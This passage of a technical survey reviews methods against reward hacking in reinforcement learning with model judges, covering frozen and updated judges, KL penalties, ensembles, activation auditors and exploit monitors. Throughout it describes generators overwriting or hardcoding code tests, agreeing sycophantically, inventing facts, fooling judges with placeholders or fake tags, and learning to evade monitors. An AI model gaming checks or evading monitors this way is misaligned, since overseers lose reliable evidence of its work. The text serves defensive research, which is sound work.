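Counting malformed verdicts can also reveal a run that has gone wrong. In one of Wahi's prompt-improvement runs, the optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped returning usable scores, and the surrounding code silently recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because 3 was close to the average human score, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system promoted the broken prompt.

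### Using a second judge

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded Qwen3-8B's answers to a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose at first, but Claude's peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, Claude's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

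Yang and colleagues look at whether the two judges' scores rise or fall and ignore the size of the gap between them. A consistently stricter judge gives lower scores throughout, but that alone can't make its scores fall while the other judge's rise. This argument fails if the second judge's errors change as the outputs change, so Yang and colleagues also track the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the second judge rejects. Claude cost at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable for periodic tests but not for scoring every training output.

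Even a stronger second judge can miss a failure, as Liu and colleagues' gold judge did with the invented usage policies. Mahmoud and colleagues found that two judges with the same incomplete rubric can also agree on a worse answer.

General benchmarks scored by language models have this weakness too. Wang and colleagues trained one generator with a bonus for self-praise and another without it. The generator trained with the bonus scored lower on a strict test of instruction following (23.7 against 33.3) but higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favoured the exploit.

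### Reading outputs and planting impossible cases

Reading outputs exposed the placeholder exploit while the reward curve looked excellent. The highest-scored outputs are the best ones to read, because exploits are concentrated there. If 10% of those outputs contain an exploit, a random sample of 30 of them has a 96% chance of including at least one example. The reader should see exactly the text the judge was given, along with any reasoning the judge wrote. In the placeholder case, that reasoning would have shown where the missing idea came from.

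Wahi adds test cases that no honest agent can pass, a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising the exploit. In one contract-review test, agents with access to files containing the expected answers passed all 47 cases, including one whose expected answer was a mistake that no sensible analysis would produce. Without access to the files, the same system passed 68.1%.

A developer could adapt this idea to a judge that uses references by attaching deliberately wrong references to a few test questions. Correct answers should then fail, so if the judge still accepts answers often, that would suggest it isn't checking what the generator wrote. This test would catch many trivial outputs and placeholders, although nobody has tried it during training against a frozen judge.

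### Testing a repaired judge

After finding an exploit, developers often rewrite the judge's prompt until it handles a set of labelled examples correctly. The judge's accuracy on those examples then overstates its accuracy on new ones. Wahi tuned a judge of code quality on 15 software directories until it gave exactly the reference score for 80% of them. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. If the 15 were part of the 54, it matched about 41% of the other 39. The original prompt had already matched 46.3% of the full set, so months of tuning added only 5.6 percentage points there.

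Part of the drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the other 39. Either way, agreement on the tuning examples was a poor guide to agreement elsewhere.

Similar caution applies to the judge that Salimi and colleagues eventually adopted. They tested more than 50 prompting strategies on the same 177 examples, which seven experts had labelled and which included exploits from earlier runs. A single call to the judge had a precision of 0.85 (85% of the ideas it accepted were good matches). In the final version, two analysts debate before an evaluator decides. This raised precision to 1.00, but the judge accepted only 30% of the good matches.

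The judge's reported accuracy of 0.78 implies that the set contained about 56 good matches, of which it accepted about 17. It accepted no bad matches, but with so few acceptances, the true error rate among accepted ideas could be as high as about 16%. The repeated use of the same examples adds further uncertainty. A stronger test would use new examples, including outputs from a generator that has trained against the repaired judge.

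## Holding the generator back while the judge stays frozen

A developer may be unable to retrain a judge because another company owns it, or because labels for the generator's latest outputs cost too much. If the developer adds a rule that rejects a known exploit, the generator may just switch to another. The developer can also limit how far or how long the generator trains, combine the scores of several judges, or add a detector that lowers the reward for suspicious outputs. These measures don't require a list of known exploits.

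### When a KL penalty helps

Results are mixed on whether the KL penalty helps. Liu and colleagues saw similar reward hacking at every penalty strength they tried, and Gao and colleagues found no measurable gain in gold score. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, kept a penalty of 0.001 throughout, but on their standard coding problems the generator still exploited a loophole in every run without a monitor.

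Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 generators on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Without restraint, the generator learned to fool the judge with excess brackets and invented HTML tags. The table shows true accuracy, with a rule-based reward for comparison.

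| Reward | Generator | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Rules | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The penalty rescued the larger generator, but that comparison has only one run per setting. The smaller generator gained 3.5 points, which is within the variation between its three seeds.

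*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers a partial explanation. With a yes-or-no judge, the optimal generator under the penalty produces accepted outputs in the same proportions as the reference model, so the penalty helps only if those proportions are better than the ones training would otherwise reach. The results in the table fit this. The larger generator was far more accurate before training than after training without the penalty, so keeping it close to its starting point helped. The smaller one started at 3.0% accuracy, and under the rule-based reward it ended almost eight points lower with the penalty than without it. In one of the paper's experiments, training without a penalty was already making the exploit rarer. A penalty of 0.3 cancelled that improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

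This doesn't explain why the penalty failed for Liu and colleagues, whose Llama generator was competent from the start. The algorithm may matter. In standard GRPO the penalty weakens as scores converge, but Ackermann and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which avoids this. The type of exploit may matter too, because the penalty is heavier for invented tags, which the reference model rarely writes, than for fluent text. Nobody has tested these explanations side by side, so a developer needs a hidden check to choose the penalty's strength.

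Ackermann and colleagues also tried replacing the reference model with the current generator at fixed intervals during training. On a summarisation task scored by a gold reward model, this raised a 1-billion-parameter generator's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, but it didn't help the best of the four generators they tested. In theory, i rounds of this should lead to the same optimum as a single penalty of β/i, but no fixed penalty matched it, so the benefit seems to come from the path training takes.

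Ackermann and colleagues prefer gradient regularisation, which drops the KL penalty and subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the training gradient from the objective. It assumes that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the judge's score, where a small change in the generator's weights would lose the reward. The extra calculation raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is minor beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the outputs. The supporting proof assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour an exploit if the judge overrates a broad, flat region of outputs.

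### Choosing when to stop

Early stopping uses a checkpoint saved before real quality falls. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, stopping when validation accuracy peaked avoided a collapse late in training. But it did not fix the judge's weakness, and a developer who stops early also gives up any later improvement.

The right moment to stop training is hard to identify without a measure of real quality. *EvalStop* (2026) compared stopping rules for a platform that runs many training jobs. Stopping every job at a fixed point saved the most computing time but cut off 64.5% of the healthy runs. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught only 38.3% of the runs with reward hacking and interrupted 24.7% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar point in both. A rule that used separate evaluation scores interrupted 1.5% of the healthy runs, and 98.3% of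 its alarms were correct.

KL divergence isn't a reliable signal either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with GRPO and tested early checkpoints on 84 held-out examples. Between steps 15 and 45, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% while the reward rose and the logged KL divergence stayed below 0.01. Accuracy also fell on a larger set of 320 examples, where it had dropped by 43 points by the end of training.

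A stopping point from one task may also be wrong for another. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared reward with true performance on three tasks. When the exploit was agreeing with users, reward and true performance rose together for a long time before diverging. When the exploit was writing longer answers, true performance peaked early. When it was gaming code tests, true performance collapsed soon after the generator discovered the exploit.

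### Ensembles and conservative scores

Several reward models can restrain a generator if it has to satisfy all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses, and in some experiments Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, and the reward models in the main experiments had 44 million.

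They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. An invented example with a multiple of 0.5 shows the difference:

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
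| Exploit that fools all five | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks the one-model exploit above the good answer, while the two conservative scores rank it below. None of the three scores rules out an exploit that every model overrates.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the conservative scores showed no over-optimisation, even with noisy labels, but the mean did over-optimise when the labels were noisy. All three methods improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones.

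Under reinforcement learning, the conservative scores reduced over-optimisation but removed it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, removing it took a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance significantly.

Like a panel of language-model judges, such an ensemble can't average away errors that its members share. Averaging away the other errors still helps, because gains carry over to the true reward when the reward model is close to it on the starting model's outputs, as *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves. But *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges reflects the part of their errors that averaging cancels, so a variance penalty can't detect an error that all the judges share. The same paper cites earlier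 evidence that ensembles work better when their members already differ before reward-model training. The ensemble members in the study by Coste and colleagues differed only in their random seeds.

Combining evaluators from different model families may not stop the generator from exploiting them. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* averaged scores from the generator and three frozen models from other families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training as the generator learned to produce formulaic reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly.

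Using an ensemble as the judge multiplies the computation needed to train and run it. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that need less, such as putting several scoring heads on one shared network or averaging the weights of several reward models into one. Sharing more of the network saves computation but reduces how much the members can disagree.

### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi and colleagues add a detector that reads the reward model's internal activations. They reason that an exploit and a good response can receive the same score while producing different activations. The reward model stays frozen in both stages of their method.

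In the first stage, a language model called the hacker searches for exploits while a small network, the auditor, learns to recognise them. The hacker maximises

R + 0.5·log A − 0.1·D,

where R is the reward model's score, A is the auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuine, and D is the KL divergence from the hacker's starting point. A response that the auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.05, while one at 10% loses 1.15.

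The auditor's genuine examples are responses that people preferred and that pass a task-specific check. Its examples of exploits come from the hacker. They score higher than the preferred response, but the change in activations from a rejected response to an exploit points in a different direction than the change from the rejected response to the preferred one. At first the auditor updates once for every five hacker updates, and later only when the hacker is evading it. A store of 1,000 earlier exploits keeps the auditor from forgetting them.

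In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a fresh generator on the reward R·A^γ, where R is the original reward and A is the auditor's score. They set γ to 2 for agreement with users and for length, and to 3 for code. In a test on high-scoring responses, the auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ at 2, a genuine response with the average score keeps about 79% of its reward, and an exploit keeps about 4%. R must be positive, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would bring it closer to zero and help the exploit.

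The tasks measured whether a model abandons correct answers when a user disagrees (sycophancy), how long its responses are, and whether it games visible code tests by hardcoding outputs or changing the tests. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length in tokens | Code gaming | Held-out code tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
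| No defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Mean of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor also reduced code gaming from 60.8% to 21.8% for Llama-2-7B and from 55.2% to 16.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B. It did better than retraining the reward model on the same hacker's outputs, so the gain didn't come only from the extra data. Even so, Llama-3.1-8B gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

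The auditor works best on exploits like those it trained on. An auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to just 48.2%. Its accuracy is also unclear. Beigi and colleagues report that it ranks a genuine response above an exploit 82% of the time on average, but their error rates of 4–9% would imply at least 85%. The two figures probably come from different test sets. The method also requires access to the reward model's activations, which a developer who pays for a closed judge doesn't have.

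In the second stage, the generator again trains against a frozen judge, whose score is now R·A^γ. An exploit has to fool both the reward model and the auditor, so fewer should succeed, but any that do will keep earning a high reward. Beigi and colleagues expect the auditor to keep catching exploits because it has already trained against a hacker that was trying to evade it. The same difficulty applies to any detector whose verdict enters the reward, because the generator is then trained to satisfy the detector too.

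### Monitors that penalise or discard outputs

Wong and colleagues compared ways of using a detector's verdict in three environments, with ten runs per setting in each. The generator, Qwen3-4B, could pass a coding task by overwriting the tests, earn half marks on a medical question by agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, or raise a biography's score by inventing facts. It learned all three exploits without seeding. The detector was either a probe, a small classifier that read the generator's activations, or a language model that read the generator's output.

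When a monitor flagged an output, Wong and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from its reward, subtracted a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, or discarded the output so that its reward did not affect the update. With the basic fixed penalty, most coding runs still ended in reward hacking.

The rewards in the coding task show how accurate a monitor has to be. Code that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flagged output loses 3. Suppose the monitor is right with probability p about both exploits and honest attempts. An exploit earns 3.5 − 3p on average. If the generator solves a share s of the problems, an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3(1 − p), which is higher when

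p > 1 − s/2.

The monitor must be right more than 90% of the time at the initial success rate of 20%, but only 75% of the time at a success rate of 50%. Easier problems should therefore help, and they did even without a monitor. On an easier set, 60% of runs ended in reward hacking, compared with all runs on the standard set.

A monitor that is accurate before training can still fail during it. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy, whose errors were random, worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Real monitors make systematic errors, and generators sometimes learned to evade these monitors, especially when the penalty made up much of the reward.

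Weak penalties hardly reduced exploitation. Stronger ones reduced it more but could also make the generator stop solving problems, which happened in 40% of runs with a proportional probe penalty at double weight.

Discarding outputs avoids that pressure but doesn't teach the generator that the exploit is bad. Even with perfect labels, four of ten runs ended in reward hacking. The labels counted an output as an exploit only if it overwrote the tests and failed to solve the problem. Correct solutions that also overwrote the tests stayed in training, and rewarding them made overwriting more common.

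Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with more sensitive monitors. One version discarded outputs flagged by probes, and the other used stronger language models for the penalties. In the medical task, both versions reduced exploitation by 22–23 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole. In the biography task, the language-model version reduced it by 86 points, but the probe version reduced it by only nine.

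These gains had drawbacks. The more sensitive probe wrongly flagged 48% of held-out medical responses that contained no exploit, so discarding flagged outputs could waste much of the training data. In the biography task, training with the better language-model monitor raised the share of the generator's claims supported by Wikipedia from 23% to 32%, but training without the loophole had reached 49%.

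## Updating the judge during training

Updating the judge can correct errors that restraining the generator leaves in place, but it requires new labels or reference data. Several teams have trained the same generator against both a frozen judge and an updated one, and in each case the frozen judge failed first.

### Imitating a stronger model

Chi and colleagues train a small model (the student) to imitate a large one (the teacher) using a method they call generative adversarial distillation. Outsiders can see only the text that their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, produces, so the student can't copy its probabilities directly. They collected the teacher's responses to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The student is the generator, and the judge learns to tell the student's responses from the teacher's.

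For each prompt, let t be the teacher's response, s the student's, and D the judge's score. The judge minimises

log(1 + exp(D(s) − D(t))),

which is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the teacher's response leads by two points. The student earns D(s) as its reward and trains with GRPO in groups of eight, so it pushes up the same quantity that the judge pushes down.

For the comparison with a frozen judge, the student first imitated the teacher's responses for one epoch (one pass through the data). Chi and colleagues then held the student fixed, trained the judge on the student's outputs for two epochs, froze the judge and began reinforcement learning. After about 300 steps, the student wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's averaged about 330. This didn't happen when the judge was updated during training.

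An idealised judge helps explain the difference. If the teacher writes a response with probability p and the student writes it with probability q, the score that minimises the judge's loss is

D = log(p/q) + a constant.

The score therefore falls as the student writes the response more often. Suppose the teacher gives long answers 60% of the time and the student 50%, so the judge scores long answers a little higher. An updated judge scores both lengths equally once the student reaches 60%, and scores short answers higher if the student overshoots to 90%. A frozen judge keeps rewarding length however common it becomes. The formula for the optimum with a KL penalty puts the odds of a long answer at 1.5^(1/β). A β of 1 would give the teacher's 60%, but 0.1 gives 98%, and Chi and colleagues used 0.001 in their main runs. Freezing such a judge can thus greatly exaggerate a small, real difference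 between the two models, even if the judge made no mistakes when training began.

Chi and colleagues describe the updated judge as stable over thousands of steps, which is a little generous. The run lasted about 2,400 steps, and the first third was warm-up, leaving about 1,600 steps of adversarial training. For the reported scores, they picked the checkpoint that GPT-4o rated highest among those with an acceptable response length. Even so, the five students' responses were 13–33% longer than the teacher's on the main test set.

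The students improved with adversarial training. GPT-4o's score for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7, while ordinary imitation reached 50.6. Human raters preferred the adversarially trained student more than half the time in almost all comparisons with the untrained or ordinarily distilled model.

### Fresh labels for a maths judge

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updated a judge that is supposed to reward correct answers. The judge is a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters that takes a maths problem, the reference answer and the generator's response as input. The paper trained two small generators, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, on 10,000 problems using GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.001.

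Against the frozen judge, Qwen's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, as the average reward jumped to nearly 1.0. The trained model's reported accuracy is 29.7%. Over five benchmarks it averaged 29.2%, down from 54.9% before training. (The paper's printed average of 38.9% doesn't match its five scores.) With an updated judge, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy on MATH500 reached 58.05%.

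The fresh labels come from Math-Verify, a program that extracts a final answer and compares it with the reference. Hong and colleagues first tested it on 1,098 labelled responses. It accepted 360, of which 345 were right, a precision of 96%. But it accepted only 63% of the right responses, because it often failed to parse answers in unusual formats. Its acceptances are therefore trustworthy labels, but its rejections are less reliable, since 28% of the responses it rejected were right.

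For each problem, the judge trains on a pair of responses. The first is a response by the generator that Math-Verify accepts. The second is a language model's rewrite of that response that ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify checks that this answer does not match the reference. The judge learns to score the original above the rewrite. If Math-Verify accepts none of the generator's responses to a problem, the judge does not train on that problem.

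The judge never trains on the exploits, since all its negative examples are made by altering correct solutions. Hong and colleagues believe the updates close off exploits as the generator develops, but their experiments don't show how. The judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed within about half a point of 89.7% throughout, so a static test would have shown almost no effect from the updates, even though training collapsed without them and improved steadily with them.

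Updating the judge gave only slightly better results than using Math-Verify directly as the reward. Over the five benchmarks, Qwen averaged 58.02% with the updated judge and 57.48% with Math-Verify, while Llama averaged 42.69% and 42.19%. These updates require reference answers and Math-Verify, so anyone who has both could use Math-Verify as the reward instead and lose about half a point. An updated judge might help more on tasks where a precise rule recognises far fewer of the right answers, but Hong and colleagues didn't test one.

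### When an updated judge also fails

In video generation, a frozen judge can fail within minutes. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, which turns a text prompt into a short video by gradually removing noise from a compressed representation. The judge scores this representation directly, so the generator can follow the gradient of the judge's score.

Against a frozen judge, the reward levelled off near 0.95 within about 20 updates. The generated videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. An extra loss that tied the generator to real videos slowed this decline, but after 1,000 steps many of the generated videos were static.

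Su and colleagues then updated the judge on real videos and the generator's latest ones. The table shows what happened to the share of videos with substantial motion and to a separate score for image quality.

| Training | Step | Videos with motion | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 68.1% | 67.9 |
| Frozen judge | 1,000 | 27.8% | 64.2 |
| Updated judge, fixed target | 300 | 89.7% | 63.8 |
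| Updated judge, fixed target | 750 | 19.4% | 62.1 |
| Updated judge, full method | 600 | 86.7% | 64.4 |

With the first version of the updated judge, the videos became livelier and then almost static. Meanwhile, scores for smoothness and consistency rose, because a video that doesn't move is consistent from frame to frame. A developer who monitored only those scores would have seen an improvement.

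Su and colleagues trace this failure to the generator's target, which was a judge score of 0.9. The judge could barely tell real videos from generated ones and scored both at about 0.55. The generator could never reach the target, so the loss kept changing it at every step. Su and colleagues replaced the fixed target with the score of a real video for the same prompt at the same noise level. The loss is then zero whenever the generated video scores at least as high as the real one, which happened on 44% of steps. In runs from a shared checkpoint, 69% of videos still had motion after 100 steps with the relative target, compared with 57% with the fixed one.

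The full method also pulls the judge's internal features for a generated video towards those for the matching real video. This raised the share of videos with motion by another 12 to 15 points, partly because the generator copied the movement in the real videos. Image quality remained below that of the untrained generator. The exact gains are uncertain, because a list of individual runs in the same paper gives 82–85% for motion and about 61 for image quality at step 600. Step 600 is at most 200 steps after the shared checkpoint, so the experiment would have missed a slower collapse.

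### Retraining between rounds

Developers who rely on human preferences can't collect labels after every training step, so they usually train the generator for a while, gather preferences on its new outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this procedure with the gold-model design that Gao and colleagues introduced. The generator had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the gold model compared pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and the generator then trained for 6,000 steps.

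In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats and ended below zero. By the fourth round, with judges retrained on new preferences, the score stayed positive even at high divergences. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained in every version. The shrinking gains fit the logarithmic estimate by Gao and colleagues, in which a second round adds 0.69 units and a fourth adds only 0.29.

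Training each new judge on the preferences from all the rounds so far worked best. This quadrupled the data by the fourth round, so some of the improvement came from having more labels rather than newer ones. But judges trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also did far better than the first judge, which suggests that labels on current outputs help on their own. However, the first judge had fewer than the roughly 2,000 comparisons that reward models needed in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so a developer who starts with more data may gain less from retraining.

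Combining the judges from different rounds was less effective. Averaging their scores or their weights was little better than using the latest judge alone. With the larger judges, though, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one worked nearly as well as pooling all the data.

Restarting the generator each round from the original fine-tuned model was the most robust option. When the generator continued from the previous round, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Its outputs had become too uniform for a better judge to have much effect. Starting from a blend of old and new weights gave steady improvement, but the runs that had over-optimised most severely still didn't recover. A developer who discovers an exploit should therefore retrain the judge and return to a generator checkpoint from before the exploit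 spread.

### Keeping the two sides in balance

The generator exploits an updated judge that learns too slowly, much as it would a frozen one. If the judge learns too fast, its scores can stop being useful for training the generator, as happens in generative adversarial networks.

A warm-up before adversarial training prevents an early mismatch between the student and the judge. Chi and colleagues trained the student to imitate the teacher for one epoch while training the judge on the same data. For Qwen2.5-7B, they also tested leaving out either the student's warm-up or the judge's. The table gives GPT-4o's scores on the main test set and the average of its scores on three other sets.

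| Training | Main test set | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Adversarial, full warm-up | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| Adversarial, generator not warmed up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Adversarial, judge not warmed up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without its own warm-up, the judge gave the generator so little useful feedback that adversarial training did no better than imitation. A stronger judge didn't help either. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 47.8 on the main test set when trained with a 7-billion-parameter judge, compared with 48.9 when trained with a judge its own size.

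The best update frequency varies widely. Su and colleagues update the judge ten times for each generator update, which is practical because they train only a small part of the judge. Chi and colleagues alternate between one judge update and one generator update. In a study of live musical accompaniment, the judge needed far fewer updates.

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to play chords along with a melody without seeing upcoming notes. Frozen reward models scored how well the chords fitted the melody. With these rewards alone, the generator kept repeating a few safe chords, so the researchers added a judge, trained alongside the generator, to distinguish its chord sequences from those in real songs. If the judge gives a sequence a probability D of being real, the generator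 receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D).

For the first 200 steps, the judge trained after every fifth generator update. After that, it trained only when the generator was fooling it, meaning that the extra reward, averaged over the last three steps, exceeded 1.0 (a D of about 0.63). A 1,000-step run had 40 judge updates in the first 200 steps and 27 in the remaining 800, or about one every 30 steps.

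The effective number of distinct chord patterns rose from 20.8 without the co-trained judge to 26.6 with it, close to the 27.9 in real songs. The chords also fitted the melody slightly better. Twelve experienced musicians then played with three systems and rated the system trained with the co-trained judge significantly higher for speed of adaptation and sense of control than an earlier system trained without one.

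The judge in the video experiment trained about 150 times as often per generator update as the judge in the music experiment, so a ratio of judge to generator updates that works for one task is a poor guide to another. A rule that responds to the state of training probably transfers more easily. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for a judge that learns to tell a language model's outputs from human demonstrations. It updates the judge only when the judge's accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80%. For the first 20 steps, only the judge trains.

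A judge that trains only on recent outputs can forget an exploit it had learned to reject. The generator may then return to that exploit, producing a cycle like the rotation in two-player training described earlier. The usual protection is a replay buffer, a store of earlier outputs that the judge keeps training on. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trained a model to reason by having a critic compare its answers with an expert's. Without a replay buffer, the critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and training eventually collapsed. Damani and colleagues use two buffers. One holds the most recent outputs and the other holds a random sample from the whole run, and each supplies half of the generated examples in the judge's batches.

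Developers can also control which differences the judge can learn. Damani and colleagues train it only on outputs that have passed a separate correctness check, so that its training isn't taken up with telling obvious failures from human work. When they gave it whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generator's stories swung up and down. Training was more stable when another language model first summarised each story's plot, style and tone for the judge. Wu and colleagues gave their judge only the chords. When it also received the melody, the number of distinct patterns fell to 23.5, perhaps because the judge could then memorise particular songs.

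These measures reduce instability but don't remove it, and Damani and colleagues list it among the main remaining problems of their method. Each measure also adds settings that a developer has to choose.

### Resemblance and correctness

A judge that learns to separate generated outputs from reference data rewards resemblance to that data. Whether this makes the outputs correct depends on how easily the judge can recognise correctness. Damani and colleagues tested this by training a generator to fix bugs in Python programs, using only the judge's score as the reward. The generator learned to make small edits, as human programmers do, but its fixes passed the tests no more often than before training.

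Their full method multiplies two rewards. The first is 1 if the output passes a fixed check and 0 otherwise. The second is the updated judge's estimate of how likely the output is to have come from the demonstrations. On the bug-fixing task, the share of programs that passed the tests rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits remained small. When the tests were the only reward, accuracy also rose, but the generator tended to rewrite whole programs.

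In a story-writing task, the fixed check was a frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which compared each generated story with a human one and chose the better. When the generator trained on these verdicts alone, more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. Adding the updated judge kept the style much closer to human writing. A different judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the resulting stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training but slightly below the rate with the frozen judge alone.

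The clearest test of reward hacking used a puzzle in which the generator had to combine three or four integers to reach a target. It returned one file with its solution and another with the tests, so it could cheat by changing the tests. The demonstrations came from the language model o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. When the generator trained only on whether its solution passed its own copy of the tests, it cheated more than 96% of the time, with or without a KL penalty. With the updated judge, it cheated 1% of the time, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

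Cheating appeared in that run around step 30, but then fell back almost to zero. Damani and colleagues suspect that the judge learned to recognise it once it became common. An ideal judge would also score cheating lower as it became more common. If a kind of output makes up a share ρ of the demonstrations and a share π of the generator's passing outputs, an ideal judge gives it a score of ρ/(ρ + π). With cheating in 10% of the demonstrations, the scores would be as follows.

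| Share of passing outputs that cheat | Score for cheating | Score for honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Once cheating makes up more than 10% of the passing outputs, honest solutions earn more. Below 10%, however, an ideal judge would encourage cheating until it was as common as in the demonstrations. The generator's actual cheating rate of 1% is lower than this theory predicts, and the experiment doesn't explain why. Other training runs may not turn out as well, so developers should remove known exploits from the reference data.

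Multiplying the two rewards was important in this task. If they are added instead, a cheating output still earns 1 for passing the tests, even when the judge is certain it isn't a demonstration. Multiplying them brings that output's total reward close to zero.

A judge that scores resemblance to real examples can also miss faults that a simple rule would catch. Wu and colleagues used fixed penalties for invalid sequences, long silences, stopping early and repeating a chord too often. When they removed these penalties, the generator exploited the remaining rewards by writing sequences that broke the basic chord format, even though the co-trained judge was still learning from real songs. When they restored only the penalty for invalid sequences, the generator produced usable music again.

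Labels within the reference data can make the judge more discerning. Su and colleagues train their judge on pairs of real videos to score the better one higher. Without this training, the judge could succeed by spotting generator artefacts that viewers wouldn't notice, and its scores would be a poor measure of quality.

When a task has neither known answers nor suitable reference data, a language model can look for exploits while the reward model stays frozen. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically reads the generator's outputs and writes penalties for bad behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies these penalties to every output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks,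 whereas adding the penalties allowed longer training and better final results. The method still helped after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the behaviours it had uncovered, so retraining once did not remove the need for continued updates. However, the language model can penalise only what it recognises as bad, so it may miss plausible errors.

### Learning from its own verdicts

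If a judge's only new labels are its own verdicts, updating it adds no information about what is right. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer a 0.6 probability of being right. If its training labels are sampled from that probability, about 60% of them will be "right", and retraining will leave the estimate at 0.6 on average. If the developer keeps only the more likely verdict, every label will be "right", and retraining will make the error worse by pushing the estimate towards 1.

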